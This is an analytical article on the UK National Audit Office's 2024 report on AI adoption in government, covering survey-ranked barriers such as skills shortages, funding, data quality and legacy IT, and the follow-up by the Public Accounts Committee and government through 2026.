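# The UK National Audit Office's 2024 report on AI in government: skills, data quality and legacy IT as barriers

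## The 2024 report, its survey and how the barriers ranked

The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) examines how well the UK government had prepared to use artificial intelligence (AI) in public services. The National Audit Office (NAO) is the independent body that audits central government spending and reports on it to Parliament. Much of the report is based on a survey in which 87 government bodies described their use of AI and the barriers to using it more. The barriers they named most often were shortages of people with AI skills and of money. Of the thirteen barriers, poor data ranked fourth and inadequate digital infrastructure ninth.

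The NAO audits departments' accounts and also writes value-for-money reports, which examine an area of spending, judge whether the public has had good value from it, and recommend changes. In March 2024 there was little AI spending to judge, so the NAO looked at whether the government had the plans, people and lines of responsibility it would need, while there was still time to change them.

The NAO can make recommendations but cannot force departments to follow them. Much of its pressure on them comes through the Public Accounts Committee (PAC), a House of Commons committee that questions officials on NAO reports and makes its own recommendations. The government must accept or reject each of these in a published reply called a Treasury Minute. The PAC opened its inquiry on 31 October 2024 and questioned officials on 30 January 2025, but did not publish *Use of AI in Government* (2025) until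 26 March, a year after the NAO had reported. In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), dated June, the government agreed with every recommendation. Letters to the committee followed from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry then responsible. The PAC's inquiry page lists one of 18 November 2025. Three more came in 2026: DSIT's letters of 11 May and 18 May, and Mian (2026), which the department's permanent secretary, its top official, signed on 14 July.

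### What the government was planning

Ministers had encouraged public bodies to use AI since at least 2018, but without much of a plan. A government review in 2019 identified seven promising projects. Officials later told the National Audit Office that no specific action or extra money had followed, though departments may have pursued some of the projects on their own. One aim of the 2021 National AI Strategy was for the public sector to set an example of safe and ethical use. In March 2022 the government disbanded the group overseeing the strategy, and it did not set up a new board until October 2023.

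The government made a second attempt in 2023. The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), which set digital policy from the Cabinet Office, started work with DSIT and HM Treasury on a strategy for AI adoption across the public sector. The draft the NAO saw had four broad aims, including better services and a more productive public sector. Every central department was to have a costed and reviewed AI adoption plan by June 2024, three months after the NAO's report came out. Deadlines for training AI specialists, civil servants in general and senior officials ran from April 2024 to April 2025. The draft had no budget or performance measures. In November 2023 the government had also announced the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a team of AI specialists that was planned to have about 70 staff and was estimated to need £101 million over five years.

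The draft reflected hopes of large savings. In autumn 2023 CDDO analysed how civil servants spend their time and estimated that AI could take over almost a third of their tasks, which it classed as routine, with gains worth billions of pounds. CDDO did not examine whether the tasks could be automated or what doing so would cost. It accepted that both questions needed more evidence and that the work would need substantial investment. The estimate therefore describes how much civil service work looks routine. It is not a forecast of savings, and the barriers in the survey are much of the reason why. Later official figures have met the same objection. In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) listed "hype" first among the barriers to digital government, and gave as its example a supposed saving of £45 billion a year from digitisation.

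### How the NAO gathered its evidence

The NAO surveyed 89 bodies in autumn 2023: 17 of the 24 ministerial departments, all 20 non-ministerial departments and 52 arm's-length bodies, which are public organisations run at a distance from ministers. The seven departments left out were small ones, such as the Northern Ireland Office. The NAO chose arm's-length bodies mainly by size, with a threshold of roughly £83 million in annual operating spending, and the 52 accounted for about 98% of all arm's-length bodies' operating spending. Eighty-seven of the 89 replied, most of them in October. The NAO wanted an answer on behalf of the whole organisation and suggested that the chief digital and information officer give it, though each body could choose who responded.

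The NAO defined AI in its survey as software that learns from data how to do a task, such as processing language, making predictions, or recognising images or voices. It left out simple rules-based automation and AI built into ordinary products, such as spam filters. It also left out staff's own use of publicly available tools, so a department could correctly report that it had no AI even if its officials used a public chatbot every day.

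The National Audit Office also used documents and interviews. It held 14 interviews with CDDO, DSIT and i.AI, eight with other government bodies and five with people from the wider technology world. It held 15 more for four case studies, which covered the Department for Work and Pensions, the Ministry of Justice, Natural England (the government's adviser on the natural environment) and the NHS AI Lab, which supported AI in health and care. It chose these four because they had experience of deploying, piloting or supporting AI, so they can illustrate what hinders bodies that try to use AI but are less useful for understanding what stops others from starting.

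The survey had considerable limits, which the NAO acknowledged openly. Respondents reported on themselves, and nobody checked their answers. The sample excluded small arm's-length bodies, the NHS, local councils and schools. The last three provide many of the public services people use, and the draft strategy was also meant for them. But the 98% response rate removes the common worry that only the keen or the aggrieved reply, and for large central government bodies the results are close to a full count of what they said about themselves.

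### Adoption in autumn 2023

Thirty-two of the 87 bodies (37%) had fully deployed at least one use of AI, and together they reported 74 uses, typically one or two each. Most of the 32 used AI to support operational decisions, such as which cases to look at first, or to improve internal processes and research. Only six had AI that dealt directly with the public. HM Revenue & Customs had a digital assistant that helped customers find information. At HM Land Registry, AI compared application forms with other registration documents and flagged differences for caseworkers. Natural England used AI to predict habitats across the country from satellite images and field records, so it did not need to survey them on foot.

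The figure of 74 may be too low, because a respondent in head office could easily have missed some uses of AI. Fifteen of the 32 bodies kept no register of the AI they had running, and only 15 said they always or usually identified AI uses at the level of the whole organisation before deployment.

More bodies had plans for AI than had working systems. Thirty-two (37%) had deployed AI, while 61 (70%) were piloting or planning it. Those 61 included 29 that already had some AI in use and 32 (also 37% of all the bodies) that had none. The remaining 23 bodies had no AI deployed, piloted or planned, though 20 of them said they were exploring opportunities. Of the 61, 82% expected to deploy the first of their new uses within twelve months. The Public Accounts Committee, reporting in March 2025, when those twelve months were up, found little evidence of successful adoption at scale.

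In later accounts of the report, "70%" can refer to any of four survey results: the share of bodies piloting or planning AI, the share that called skills a barrier, the share that called funding a barrier, and the share that rated central help with legal questions as very important. These figures come from separate questions and match by coincidence.

### The thirteen barriers

The NAO gave each body a list of thirteen possible barriers and asked how far it agreed that each was a barrier to implementing AI in its own organisation. The table merges "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree", as the NAO did. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

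| Barrier | Agree (%) | Neither (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills: difficulty recruiting or retaining staff with AI skills | 70 | 23 | 7 |
| Funding: lack of money to develop or implement AI | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Legal: lack of clarity about legal liability | 67 | 23 | 10 |
| Data: lack of available or good-quality data | 62 | 17 | 21 |
| Accuracy: risk of inaccurate or unreliable outputs | 57 | 25 | 17 |
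| Security: risk of privacy, data protection or cyber security breaches | 56 | 22 | 22 |
| Guidance: lack of guidance on developing or implementing AI | 49 | 33 | 17 |
| Trust: lack of public trust in AI | 43 | 30 | 28 |
| Infrastructure: digital infrastructure not sufficient for AI | 40 | 13 | 47 |
| Awareness: lack of awareness of clear opportunities | 37 | 17 | 46 |
| Procurement: difficulty buying AI services or systems | 31 | 37 | 32 |
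| Opportunity: absence of clear opportunities for AI | 23 | 11 | 66 |
| Demand: lack of demand from senior leaders | 15 | 24 | 61 |

The lowest-ranked barriers were leaders not wanting AI and a lack of useful things to do with it. Most bodies said neither was a barrier. They said they were willing to use AI but lacked the means and legal certainty to do so.

Equal shares of bodies agreed that skills and funding were barriers, but only 7%, about six bodies, disagreed about skills, compared with 15% for funding. Skills drew the least disagreement of any item on the list. Funding is harder to treat as a separate barrier because bodies also need money to hire specialists and replace old systems, and the NAO's report has no separate section on it.

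Infrastructure looks out of place among these barriers, since more bodies disagreed than agreed that theirs was insufficient. Yet the National Audit Office (NAO) concluded that old IT systems, together with data access and sharing, were "fundamental barriers" that would limit what the government could get from AI. The survey alone would not support that emphasis on old IT, which comes largely from the NAO's earlier audits. The survey's infrastructure item may also not capture old systems very well.

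An answer of "agree" meant that the person responding for an organisation regarded something as an obstacle. A body that had lost one data scientist to a bank would count the same as one that could not start any project because it lacked staff. The NAO did not ask respondents to rank the barriers or to estimate the delay or cost that each had caused. It also did not publish the barrier answers separately for bodies with and without AI, so the table cannot show whether those short of skills or data had deployed less AI. The bodies furthest along may have reported the most barriers because they had already run into them.

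The respondents' own positions may also have affected their answers. A chief digital officer feels the lack of staff and budget directly, and is perhaps less likely to report a lack of demand from senior leaders, being one of them. With 87 replies, each organisation accounts for a little over one percentage point, so the eight-point gap between skills and data in the table is about seven organisations. The exact order of the top four is therefore not very reliable, though the gap between them and the bottom rows is too wide to be due to chance.

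The NAO also asked how important support from the centre of government would be in eleven areas, and the answers did not closely match the barriers that bodies reported. Sharing knowledge came first, with 74% calling support for it very important, although the list of barriers had no close equivalent. Only 43% considered lack of public trust a barrier, but 67% wanted central help in building trust. By contrast, 62% saw data as a barrier but only 51% thought central support for it very important, perhaps because some bodies regarded their data as their own problem to fix.

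The 49% figure for lack of guidance was out of date by the time the report appeared, because CDDO published guidance on generative AI (systems that create text, images or code) in January 2024, after the survey had closed.

The NAO does not appear to have repeated the survey, and its later work on AI has taken other forms. Its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (May 2026) advises audit committees, and its *Productivity improvement* (October 2026) concerns a single transcription tool for probation officers. In *The NAO's AI Strategy* (August 2026), it promises to monitor adoption and build up case studies. It also intends to consider whether public bodies are missing opportunities because their data or systems are not good enough, which would come closer to measuring the effect of a barrier than the 2023 questions did.

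*Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI*, an article on the technology site Compare the Cloud, reports newer adoption figures, but they are weak evidence. In a 2026 survey of 30 departments, all used AI, compared with 81% a year earlier. The article does not make clear who ran the survey or what counted as use. The NAO's 37% came from a survey of 87 bodies of all kinds, so the two results cannot be treated as a trend. AI use has plausibly spread a great deal since 2023, but these figures do not show whether the barriers have changed.

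The 2024 report also draws on earlier NAO audits and guides. Those on digital change are *Digital Transformation in the NHS* (May 2020), *The challenges in implementing digital change* (July 2021) and *Digital transformation in government: addressing the barriers to efficiency* (March 2023). The others are *Evaluating Government Spending* (December 2021), *Financial Modelling in Government* (January 2022), and *Lessons learned: Cross-government working* with its companion good practice guide (both July 2023).

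### Who was in charge

The NAO's first finding, which does not appear in any of the thirteen rows, was that no department clearly owned the job of getting AI into public services. Within the Cabinet Office, CDDO set strategy and standards, i.AI was to build tools and share expertise, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) ran common products such as the GOV.UK website. DSIT led on AI policy for the wider economy and on innovation in the public sector. CDDO, DSIT and i.AI were to carry out the draft strategy jointly, but the draft did not specify which department would be accountable for the result. The NAO called this a risk to value for money, because it had seen in earlier cross-government programmes that without a lead department Parliament has nobody to hold to account. It also noted that the boards overseeing public sector adoption and national AI policy were largely separate.

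The government that took office in July 2024 responded by moving CDDO, GDS and i.AI into DSIT on 1 September 2024, and in January 2025 it merged them as the Government Digital Service. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Sarah Munby, then DSIT's permanent secretary, told MPs that these changes had "pretty comprehensively addressed" the confusion over accountability.

The Public Accounts Committee welcomed the move but was "seriously concerned" about whether DSIT had enough leverage over the rest of the public sector. This concern differs from the NAO's. Having a single owner makes it clear who is accountable, but it does not give that owner power over the budgets of other departments, which employ the staff, hold the data and run the old systems. In reply, the government promised through HM Treasury that named senior officials within GDS would be accountable for carrying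 out a new digital and AI roadmap. As late as 14 July 2026, Mian told the committee that DSIT's permanent secretary chaired the body overseeing digital work across government, but that it was up to departments to decide their own digital investments.

Eight days later the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was closing DSIT and dividing its work among other departments, as the government explained in a fact sheet of 22 July 2026, *Machinery of Government changes*. GDS went to the culture department, which was renamed the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Responsibility for AI strategy and for public sector AI adoption went to the Cabinet Office, where CDDO and i.AI had been when the NAO wrote its report.

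The government justified the move to the Cabinet Office on grounds of urgency, arguing that a prime minister who wants the whole civil service to adopt AI should run the effort from the centre. Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* quotes Angela Smith, a minister in the Lords, as saying that advances in AI call for "a strategic, whole-of-government approach from the centre". For GDS, the argument was that culture and technology are inseparable. The first reason is relevant to the PAC's worry about leverage, since the Cabinet Office is closer to the prime minister than DSIT was, but the second has little to do with fixing departments' computers.

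The Institute for Government, a think tank, thought the change was a mistake. Heloise Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, conceded that DSIT had at first struggled to exert influence, but argued that it had just got through one reorganisation and now had to start another. She pointed out that the minister for AI has responsibilities in two departments and that neither hosts GDS, which now includes i.AI. She also doubted that the centre of government would do better this time, because GDS had struggled to bring about digital change when it was previously in the Cabinet Office.

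Her objection bears directly on the barriers. In 2024 the NAO complained that two departments had overlapping roles in AI, but the teams working on digital skills, data and old systems were at least in the same department as those promoting AI in the public sector. Since July 2026 the Cabinet Office has been responsible for AI adoption, while GDS, which had taken on most of the work of removing the barriers, has been in a different department.

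## Skills shortages and pay competition with private employers

The National Audit Office surveyed 87 bodies, and 70% named AI skills as a barrier. Central help with developing those skills was very important to 67% and somewhat important to 32%, which leaves about one body that thought it unimportant.

These answers do not show which skills were short, but the case studies give some idea. Bodies needed people with analytical skills to see where AI might be useful and then design and build it, and digital and technology staff to put the finished system into service. One body that had run trials also stressed that operational teams, who do a department's everyday work, need enough spare capacity to test a tool and help colleagues adopt it. Matching private-sector pay for data scientists would not necessarily create that capacity.

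The government's capability framework sets out the skills that each digital and data role requires. By March 2024, CDDO had found that the framework gave little coverage to some AI-related skills. CDDO was updating it, including the entry for data scientists.

### From low pay to lost expertise

Pay rules hold civil service salaries for digital specialists below what private employers offer, so posts stay empty. Departments fill the gaps with contractors, agency workers and temporary staff, usually at a higher cost. When their contracts end, these workers take what they have learned about the department's systems with them, so the department starts its next project with little more expertise than it had before.

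*Digital transformation in government* (2023), the National Audit Office's audit of the government's 2022–2025 roadmap for digital and data, reported that departments had about 3,900 vacancies for digital, data and technology staff in April 2022 and about 4,100 that October. The NAO called this a rise of 7%, though the rounded figures give about 5%. Six months is too short to establish a trend, and vacancies also rise when departments create new posts. The 37% failure rate for digital recruitment campaigns is stronger evidence of a shortage. The NAO concluded that public sector pay did not attract the talent that the government's plans required.

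All of this concerns digital staff in general. The NAO's 2024 report repeats the vacancy figures and the conclusion on pay. AI specialists may well be harder to recruit than other digital staff, but this is an inference, because the report has no separate figures for them.

The National Audit Office (NAO) cited estimates from autumn 2023 that contingent labour made up about a third of the civil service's digital and data professionals. The government had promised to rely less on contingent labour to save money and build long-term capability. This implies that ministers thought contractors cost more than permanent staff, but the NAO did not compare their costs.

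The claim that expertise fails to build up rests mostly on interviews and examples. The National Audit Office's *The challenges in implementing digital change* (2021) cites chief digital and information officers who said they got better results when they kept core skills inside their departments. The former Department for International Development used its own staff to develop an aid management system, which delivered the intended benefits. By contrast, the programme for paying farm subsidies under the Common Agricultural Policy lacked the internal skills to meet its ambitions. These cases make the argument plausible, but they do not show how much knowledge departments lose when contractors leave.

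Government bodies also relied on outsiders for AI projects. Of the 74 AI uses they reported in 2023, they had developed 29 with commercial suppliers or other partners outside the public sector and bought five ready-made. Staff can learn from working with a supplier, but a department with few specialists of its own will find it hard to judge what the supplier is offering.

### How large the pay gap is

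The most specific pay figures come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (January 2025), which covered a public sector workforce of nearly 100,000 digital and data professionals. Drawing on that review, the Public Accounts Committee reported a pay gap of 35%, or £30,000 a year, between the public and private sectors for technical architects, who design how IT systems fit together. If the 35% is a share of private sector pay, the salaries would be roughly £86,000 in the private sector and £56,000 in the public sector.

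Horton (2025), in *Government’s plans to address civil service digital skills gap welcomed*, quoted a government report that found a similar pay gap in cyber security, with a typical central government specialist earning 35% less than private sector peers. The gap averaged 40% for chief information security officers, who run an organisation's cyber security.

Departments can already pay some specialists more under a pay framework for digital staff, but it was not used everywhere, according to the same government report. It is unclear how far pensions and other benefits make up for lower salaries. In January 2025 the government promised to assess how competitive its whole pay and benefits package for digital staff was.

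Pay is unlikely to be the only cause of the shortages. In its 2023 audit, the NAO also described recruitment as fragmented across government and noted a widespread belief that the UK did not have enough skilled people for the changes the government wanted. If that belief is right, higher salaries would help the departments that offered them, but partly by drawing staff from other public bodies.

### What auditors had found since 2015

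The National Audit Office had been reporting a similar problem for almost a decade. For *The digital skills gap in government* (2015), it surveyed 72 digital and technology leaders, and 36 replied. Twenty-nine said the pay they could offer had hurt recruitment and retention, and the same number blamed civil service recruitment processes. Twenty pointed to competition and pay differences between departments. Only 8% expected their current initiatives to close the skills gap completely, yet 23 of the 36 thought their approach would be enough to deliver the government's planned changes. The survey is weaker evidence than the 2023 survey on AI because half of those approached did not reply.

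The National Audit Office's *Capability in the civil service* (2017) reported that the government counted digital skills among its three main gaps, along with commercial and project delivery skills. The National Audit Office estimated that the government would need 2,000 more digital staff within five years, at a cost of at least £145 million a year, or about £72,500 each.

In July 2021 the National Audit Office still found a large shortage of digital staff, and the digital leaders it interviewed said the barriers from the 2015 survey were still significant. It also traced many failed projects to senior officials who had never worked on digital change and did not understand the risks they were responsible for. Digital leaders often understood those risks but could not get decision-makers' attention.

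According to the 2023 audit, CDDO estimated that 4% of civil servants were digital professionals, against an industry average of 8% to 12%. In December 2022, CDDO had warned the board overseeing the roadmap that the skills gap was getting worse. The roadmap aimed to train more than 6,500 senior officials who were not digital specialists, but only about 200 had received the training. The National Audit Office suggested that if shortages continued, the government might have to reconsider what it could realistically do.

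In September 2023, the Public Accounts Committee followed up that audit with a blunter report, *Digital transformation in government*. The committee called some of the shortages "self-inflicted", because departments were cutting or rationing digital posts while trying to double the size of the profession. It also warned departments against relying on the goodwill of staff who could earn more elsewhere, and asked them to work out what the lack of digital staff was costing them and, where necessary, to scale back their programmes.

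The NAO's 2021 report reprinted a chart from its 2015 report, and the AI report took its vacancy figures from the 2023 report, so these are not five independent findings. However, new interviews in 2021 and new recruitment data in 2023 supported the original survey's findings. Between 2015 and 2023 the government strengthened its central digital team, produced a plan and improved its workforce data, but it still could not recruit the staff it needed.

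### Pay exceptions, training and apprenticeships

The government's most direct response on pay was to let i.AI, when recruiting its central team, offer some candidates more than the civil service usually pays digital and data professionals, deciding case by case. This may well work for a team of about 70, but it doesn't change ordinary salaries in the departments that have to run the AI systems i.AI builds. It could also leave those departments worse off if their best people move to i.AI, which is plausible given the 2015 complaints about competition between departments.

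The draft AI strategy relied more on training. CDDO planned a development programme for AI specialists by April 2024 and AI awareness training for all civil servants by the end of that year. It also wanted 90% of senior civil servants to have improved their skills in using AI by April 2025. The roadmap had set a similar target of training over 90% of senior civil servants in digital and data essentials, and the poor start on that was a bad sign for the AI target.

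It is unclear whether the government met its target for training senior officials in AI by April 2025. DSIT told the Public Accounts Committee that January that many public sector leaders lacked enough technical expertise or training. The government's reply to the committee in June listed new schemes for improving skills but gave no figure for senior officials trained in AI. Even completion figures would be limited evidence of skills, because the NAO had found in 2023 that the existing digital courses for senior officials did not cover in detail the old systems and poor data their departments had to work with.

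Apprenticeships let departments train people instead of competing on pay to hire them, but the number of digital, data and technology apprentices fell from 800 in October 2021 to 637 in December 2022, a drop of 20%. The committee's complaint about rationing was partly about these posts. The government has since started TechTrack, a cross-government digital apprenticeship programme. Apprentices need years of training and experienced colleagues to learn from, so they cannot quickly replace senior engineers.

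### The committee's doubts in 2025

The Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that about half of the roles advertised in civil service digital and data campaigns in 2024 had gone unfilled. This is not directly comparable with the 37% of campaigns that the 2023 audit found had failed, because one campaign can advertise several roles and fill only some of them. Both figures suggest that recruitment often failed, but they do not prove that it was getting worse.

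DSIT told the committee that 5.4% of civil servants were in the digital and data profession. It also said the profession had the wrong mix of skills and depended too much on outsourcing for its more technical roles. In 2015, more than half of the organisations surveyed expected to use fewer consultants and large IT contractors over the next five years.

Officials described plans to advertise the attractions of public service and to bring in private sector staff through secondments and "tours of duty". The government had also said it would require every public body to have a digital leader on its executive committee by 2026. The committee remained "sceptical" that such reforms would work where earlier attempts had failed. It asked for an explanation of how and by when the reforms would close the skills gap, how the government would check that they were working, and how it would report progress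 to the public.

In the reply that HM Treasury published in June 2025, the government promised to refine the digital pay framework and to develop staff through TechTrack, an AI accelerator programme and digital secondments. It said it would monitor the results through twice-yearly reports from a Workforce Commission. It aimed to implement the recommendation by March 2026 but did not say when it expected the skills gap to close.

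The government planned to give more detail in a new digital and AI roadmap, which it expected to publish in autumn 2025 but published in January 2026. *UK Government publishes roadmap to transform public services* (Horton, 2026) described it as an action plan running to 2030, with better digital skills among its aims. In June 2026, three months after the target date, the committee was still writing to DSIT about its recommendation on skills.

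### The plan to double the digital workforce by 2030

Mian replied on 14 July 2026 with a clearer goal of raising digital, data and cyber staff from about 5% of the civil service to 10% by 2030. In a civil service of around half a million people, that would mean adding roughly 25,000 such staff in about four years, unless the civil service shrinks or departments reclassify existing staff.

Recent figures give little reason to expect such growth. The share was an estimated 4% in early 2023, 5.4% in January 2025 and "approximately 5%" in July 2026. This shows no growth since the start of 2025, although rounding and changes in who counts as a member of the profession may hide some movement. In 2023, the committee had already described departments as trying to double the size of the profession.

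The letter also contained an admission that the government does not "have clear AI demand forecasts". The 10% goal is therefore not based on an estimate of how many AI specialists departments will need. It is the midpoint of the 8% to 12% range for industry. That range may be a reasonable guide to the size of a digital workforce, but it does not show how many of those staff should be machine learning engineers, so a department could reach 10% and still be unable to build or check an AI system.

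Mian promised a plan for the growth of digital and AI skills as part of a Digital Workforce 2030 Strategy, due "by Q3". Changes to the pay framework, intended to make the civil service more competitive for specialist digital and AI roles, were due "by Q4". The letter did not say how much more these specialists would earn or who would pay for it. It listed several other schemes:

- AI and data science courses for existing civil servants
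- free technology training and certificates open to the whole civil service
- a pilot to bring experienced people back into digital careers as senior software developers

The government will also track recruitment, retention and the use of contingent labour, but the letter gave no starting figures or targets for these. If progress is too slow, the government will "consider what further action is required".

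The letter covers the 2026/27 financial year, so the third quarter probably ends in December 2026 and the fourth in March 2027. If so, neither deadline had passed by early December 2026. It is unclear whether the strategy or the pay reform has been published. DSIT has now closed, so other departments will have to meet its commitments.

Wider workforce planning also came under criticism in July 2026. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’* (2026) reported on 16 July that the NAO wanted more cross-government support for it. The head of the civil service, Antonia Romeo, has since called for new rules on pay and performance. According to EconoTimes' *UK Civil Service Chief Seeks Pay Reform to Address Staff Turnover*, she argued in November that people often move jobs because it is the quickest way to get a pay rise. She was talking about the whole civil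 service, but the same incentive would make it harder for departments to keep the digital experts they recruit.

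## Poor data quality and limited access to data

In the National Audit Office's 2023 survey, 62% of government bodies said a lack of available or good-quality data was a barrier to using AI. Only 11% said central help with data was not important.

The survey item combined two problems, poor data quality and limited access. Records may be wrong, incomplete or inconsistent with those of other departments. Sound data may also be inaccessible because officials do not know it exists, have no legal permission to use it or cannot agree terms with the department that holds it. A body could agree with the item for either reason or both, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 62% was about quality and how much about access.

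### How poor data and lack of access stop a project

An AI model that learns from past records also learns their errors. If the test records are wrong too, developers cannot tell how often the model makes mistakes. Even a well-made model can give a wrong answer about a person whose record is wrong.

Mismatched records are a problem for any project that combines data from several departments. The National Audit Office's *Challenges in using data across government* (2019) lists more than 20 identifiers for people and businesses across ten government bodies, with no common format for names, dates of birth or addresses. The same person could be Sam Jackson in one department's records and Samantha Jackson in another's. Civil Service World's *Cross-government working is not a nice to have*, which gives the Public Accounts Committee's view, reports about 13 ways of recording an address. Before a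 project can use such data, somebody has to write a rule for deciding which records belong to the same person. A looser rule finds more of the true matches but also merges more records that belong to different people.

Departments suggested to the National Audit Office that they spent 60% to 80% of their time cleaning and merging data, and one said it had used 300 people to prepare data for a large national analysis. These were rough impressions because departments did not track the time or the cost, so data teams found it hard to argue for money to fix the records at source.

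Difficulty getting access to data can delay a project even when the data is good. The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets public bodies share personal data for certain purposes, such as improving public services or preventing fraud. To add a new purpose under the public services power, officials must define it, take legal advice and persuade a review board. A minister then decides, and Parliament has to approve the regulations. Some sharing agreements took several months, so a short AI pilot could end before its data arrived. Departments were unsure what the Act allowed, and some worried about the security of their data once another body held it. They also had little financial reason to persist, because the department that paid for a data project was often not the one that benefited.

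Some limits on access to data protect people. NHS England's care.data programme was meant to link patients' GP and hospital records. NHS England paused the programme in 2014 after critics said patients had not been properly told how the NHS would use their data or that they could opt out. It later closed the programme.

The use of tax data to work out benefits illustrates both problems. To calculate Universal Credit, a benefit that changes with a claimant's earnings, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) needed the pay data that employers report to HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC). From 2012 the two departments placed staff in each other's teams, but still needed several years to build a working system.

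Once DWP had access to the data, it had to deal with quality problems. Employers occasionally report the same payment twice. The data was still good enough for HMRC, which can correct duplicates later, but not for DWP, because a duplicate immediately affects a claimant's entitlement. DWP therefore looks for duplicates and discards them.

DWP also began using the earnings data to check claims for Carer's Allowance, a benefit for unpaid carers. Its newer data-matching systems found possible overpayments faster and more accurately, but the data lacked details DWP needed, such as how long a carer had been employed or which expenses they could deduct. Officials had to check each case by hand, and large backlogs built up because there were too few staff. An AI model using the same data to pick out cases would also have lacked these details.

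### Ready-made models need less data, but not worse data

The National Audit Office argued in 2024 that AI needs large volumes of good data for training, testing and use. This applies more to models built for a particular task, such as the one used to produce Natural England's habitat maps, than to general-purpose language models, which their developers have already trained on vast amounts of text. An official can use a general-purpose model to shorten a letter, for example, without a departmental dataset.

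This kind of use has grown. According to the National Audit Office's *The Government Finance Function's strategy to 2030* (2026), government bodies increasingly pay for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, as part of their annual cloud services. The 2023 survey did not count staff's own use of public chatbots, so its 62% figure is of little use for measuring this kind of use.

Ready-made models still need good records when the answer depends on a particular case or law. In 2026 GDS, the Ministry of Justice, the National Archives and the business department tested connecting AI systems to legal datasets through Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to outside data. They brought together about 40 lawyers, engineers and others to try out uses. Think Digital Partners' *GDS and National Archives pilot highlights importance of data maturity* (2026) reports GDS's early finding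 that the results were significantly better than when models relied on their training alone.

The trial tested the models on favourable data. In the Government Digital Service's *Data maturity the foundation for AI ready public sector data* (2026), officials judged the National Archives' legislation and case law to be already close to ready for AI. Those records are also largely public, whereas benefit and tax records are personal and come from systems that often do not match. The trial supports the idea that ready-made models benefit from good records, but it did not measure how much worse they perform with bad ones. The same officials warned that even accurate data is not ready for AI if people do not understand it or manage it properly.

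AI can also help repair data, for example by flagging duplicate payments, but it cannot recover costs that nobody recorded. The finance systems that departments are now buying typically use it to find errors and clean records. Even so, the National Audit Office found that the government's financial data was limited and inconsistent, which reduced the savings available.

The argument about training data has weakened since 2023 because a department that buys a general-purpose model may need far less data. The arguments about testing and use still hold, since the department needs correct records for the model to use, reliable cases to test it on, and permission to use both.

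### What the earlier audits had found

In 2019 the National Audit Office gave three reasons for the poor state of government data: departments did not always treat it as a priority, did not understand its quality, and had grown used to working around its faults. The office also warned that adding AI to existing data could magnify the problems.

Its starkest example was the Home Office's sharing of lists of people it believed to be in the country illegally, so that other organisations could refuse them services. Reviewers examined 169 cases in which a bank or similar institution had found a prospective customer on the list, and in 17 of them the person should not have been listed. The Home Office had given other organisations access to its data without fixing the data's quality, and so spread its errors to them.

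The auditors called for common data standards and clear leadership. The government had promised in 2017 to appoint a chief data officer by 2020 but had not yet done so. WiredGov, which carries official announcements, reported that the Public Accounts Committee pressed for the appointment "as a matter of urgency". The committee also found little progress on the national data strategy announced in 2018.

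By March 2023 the government had a roadmap for 2022–2025 with six milestones for data, and CDDO reported that it had met the two due in 2022. Most of the work so far, however, consisted of frameworks and definitions. The National Audit Office still found significant faults in the data that departments used for everyday services, and described the government as starting from "a low base". CDDO had warned in December 2022 that even sustained effort might not overcome the barriers to common definitions and data sharing. One department was concerned that keeping its data staff outside its digital team put progress at risk.

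The same audit used underpaid state pensions as an example of how poor data can harm people. In 2021 DWP estimated that it had underpaid 237,000 people a total of about £1.46 billion. However, the case is weak evidence about data quality, because the auditors attributed the underpayments to human error, which they thought almost inevitable given the complex rules and the amount of manual checking.

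The National Audit Office's *Cross-government working* (July 2023) repeated three criticisms from the office's 2022 guide for senior leaders: poor data, inconsistent data and impractical sharing agreements. The 2024 report on AI made the same criticisms, so the three publications contain one repeated finding rather than three separate ones.

The July report added evidence about why departments fail to share data. In early 2022 HM Treasury and the Cabinet Office surveyed officials and received 229 replies, from 15 departments and three other bodies. Of those who replied, 63% said technical problems made sharing difficult, and 62% saw departments' unwillingness to share as a major barrier. This 62% is unrelated to the 62% in the AI survey. The National Audit Office cautioned that the respondents did not represent all officials, but among them reluctance, which better software would not fix,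 was about as common a complaint as technical problems.

### What happened to the three remedies

In March 2024 the National Audit Office described three projects for improving data. The Central Digital and Data Office was helping departments assess how well they managed their data, building an online "marketplace" where officials could find and share data, and asking departments to list the data most important to the rest of government.

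The government's guidance *Delivering the Data Maturity Assessment* (2023) aimed for every department to have useful results within twelve months, by March 2024. Departments could start with one important area, which they had considerable freedom to choose. The first assessments covered only particular business areas, and CDDO did not expect department-wide assessments to begin until autumn 2024. The government therefore drew up its plans for AI without a full picture of its own data, although the later date did not necessarily mean that departments had missed the March deadline.

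The government updated its framework, *Data Maturity Assessment for Government*, on 23 July 2026. The government does not appear to have published results across departments, so outsiders cannot tell whether data has improved. Departments also assess themselves, which makes the results useful for planning but less reliable for comparing departments.

It is unclear what happened to the marketplace after its pilot in spring 2024, or whether every department listed its essential data by the end of that April as planned. The lists were meant to feed a catalogue within the marketplace, so a delay in either project would have held back the other. The auditors had already recommended in 2019 that the government identify its critical datasets and work out how to share them easily.

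### The committee's warning and the National Data Library

In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee concluded that poor data and weak data sharing were putting AI adoption at risk, and that progress had been too slow. Like the auditors, it stressed the data that AI needs to learn. Its witnesses disagreed about how much data should be shared. The think tank Reform criticised government for being too averse to risk, while Professor Suresh Renukappa and colleagues pointed to public concern about giving sensitive data to private companies to develop AI. DSIT told the committee that public bodies needed to change their culture and consider the public's collective interest when weighing the risks of sharing.

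The committee gave DSIT six months to explain publicly how it would deal with these problems. The government agreed in its reply, published by HM Treasury, and set a target of October 2025. It said the new digital and AI roadmap would describe work on data sharing, data quality and the National Data Library, a planned service for finding and reusing public sector data. The roadmap came out three months late.

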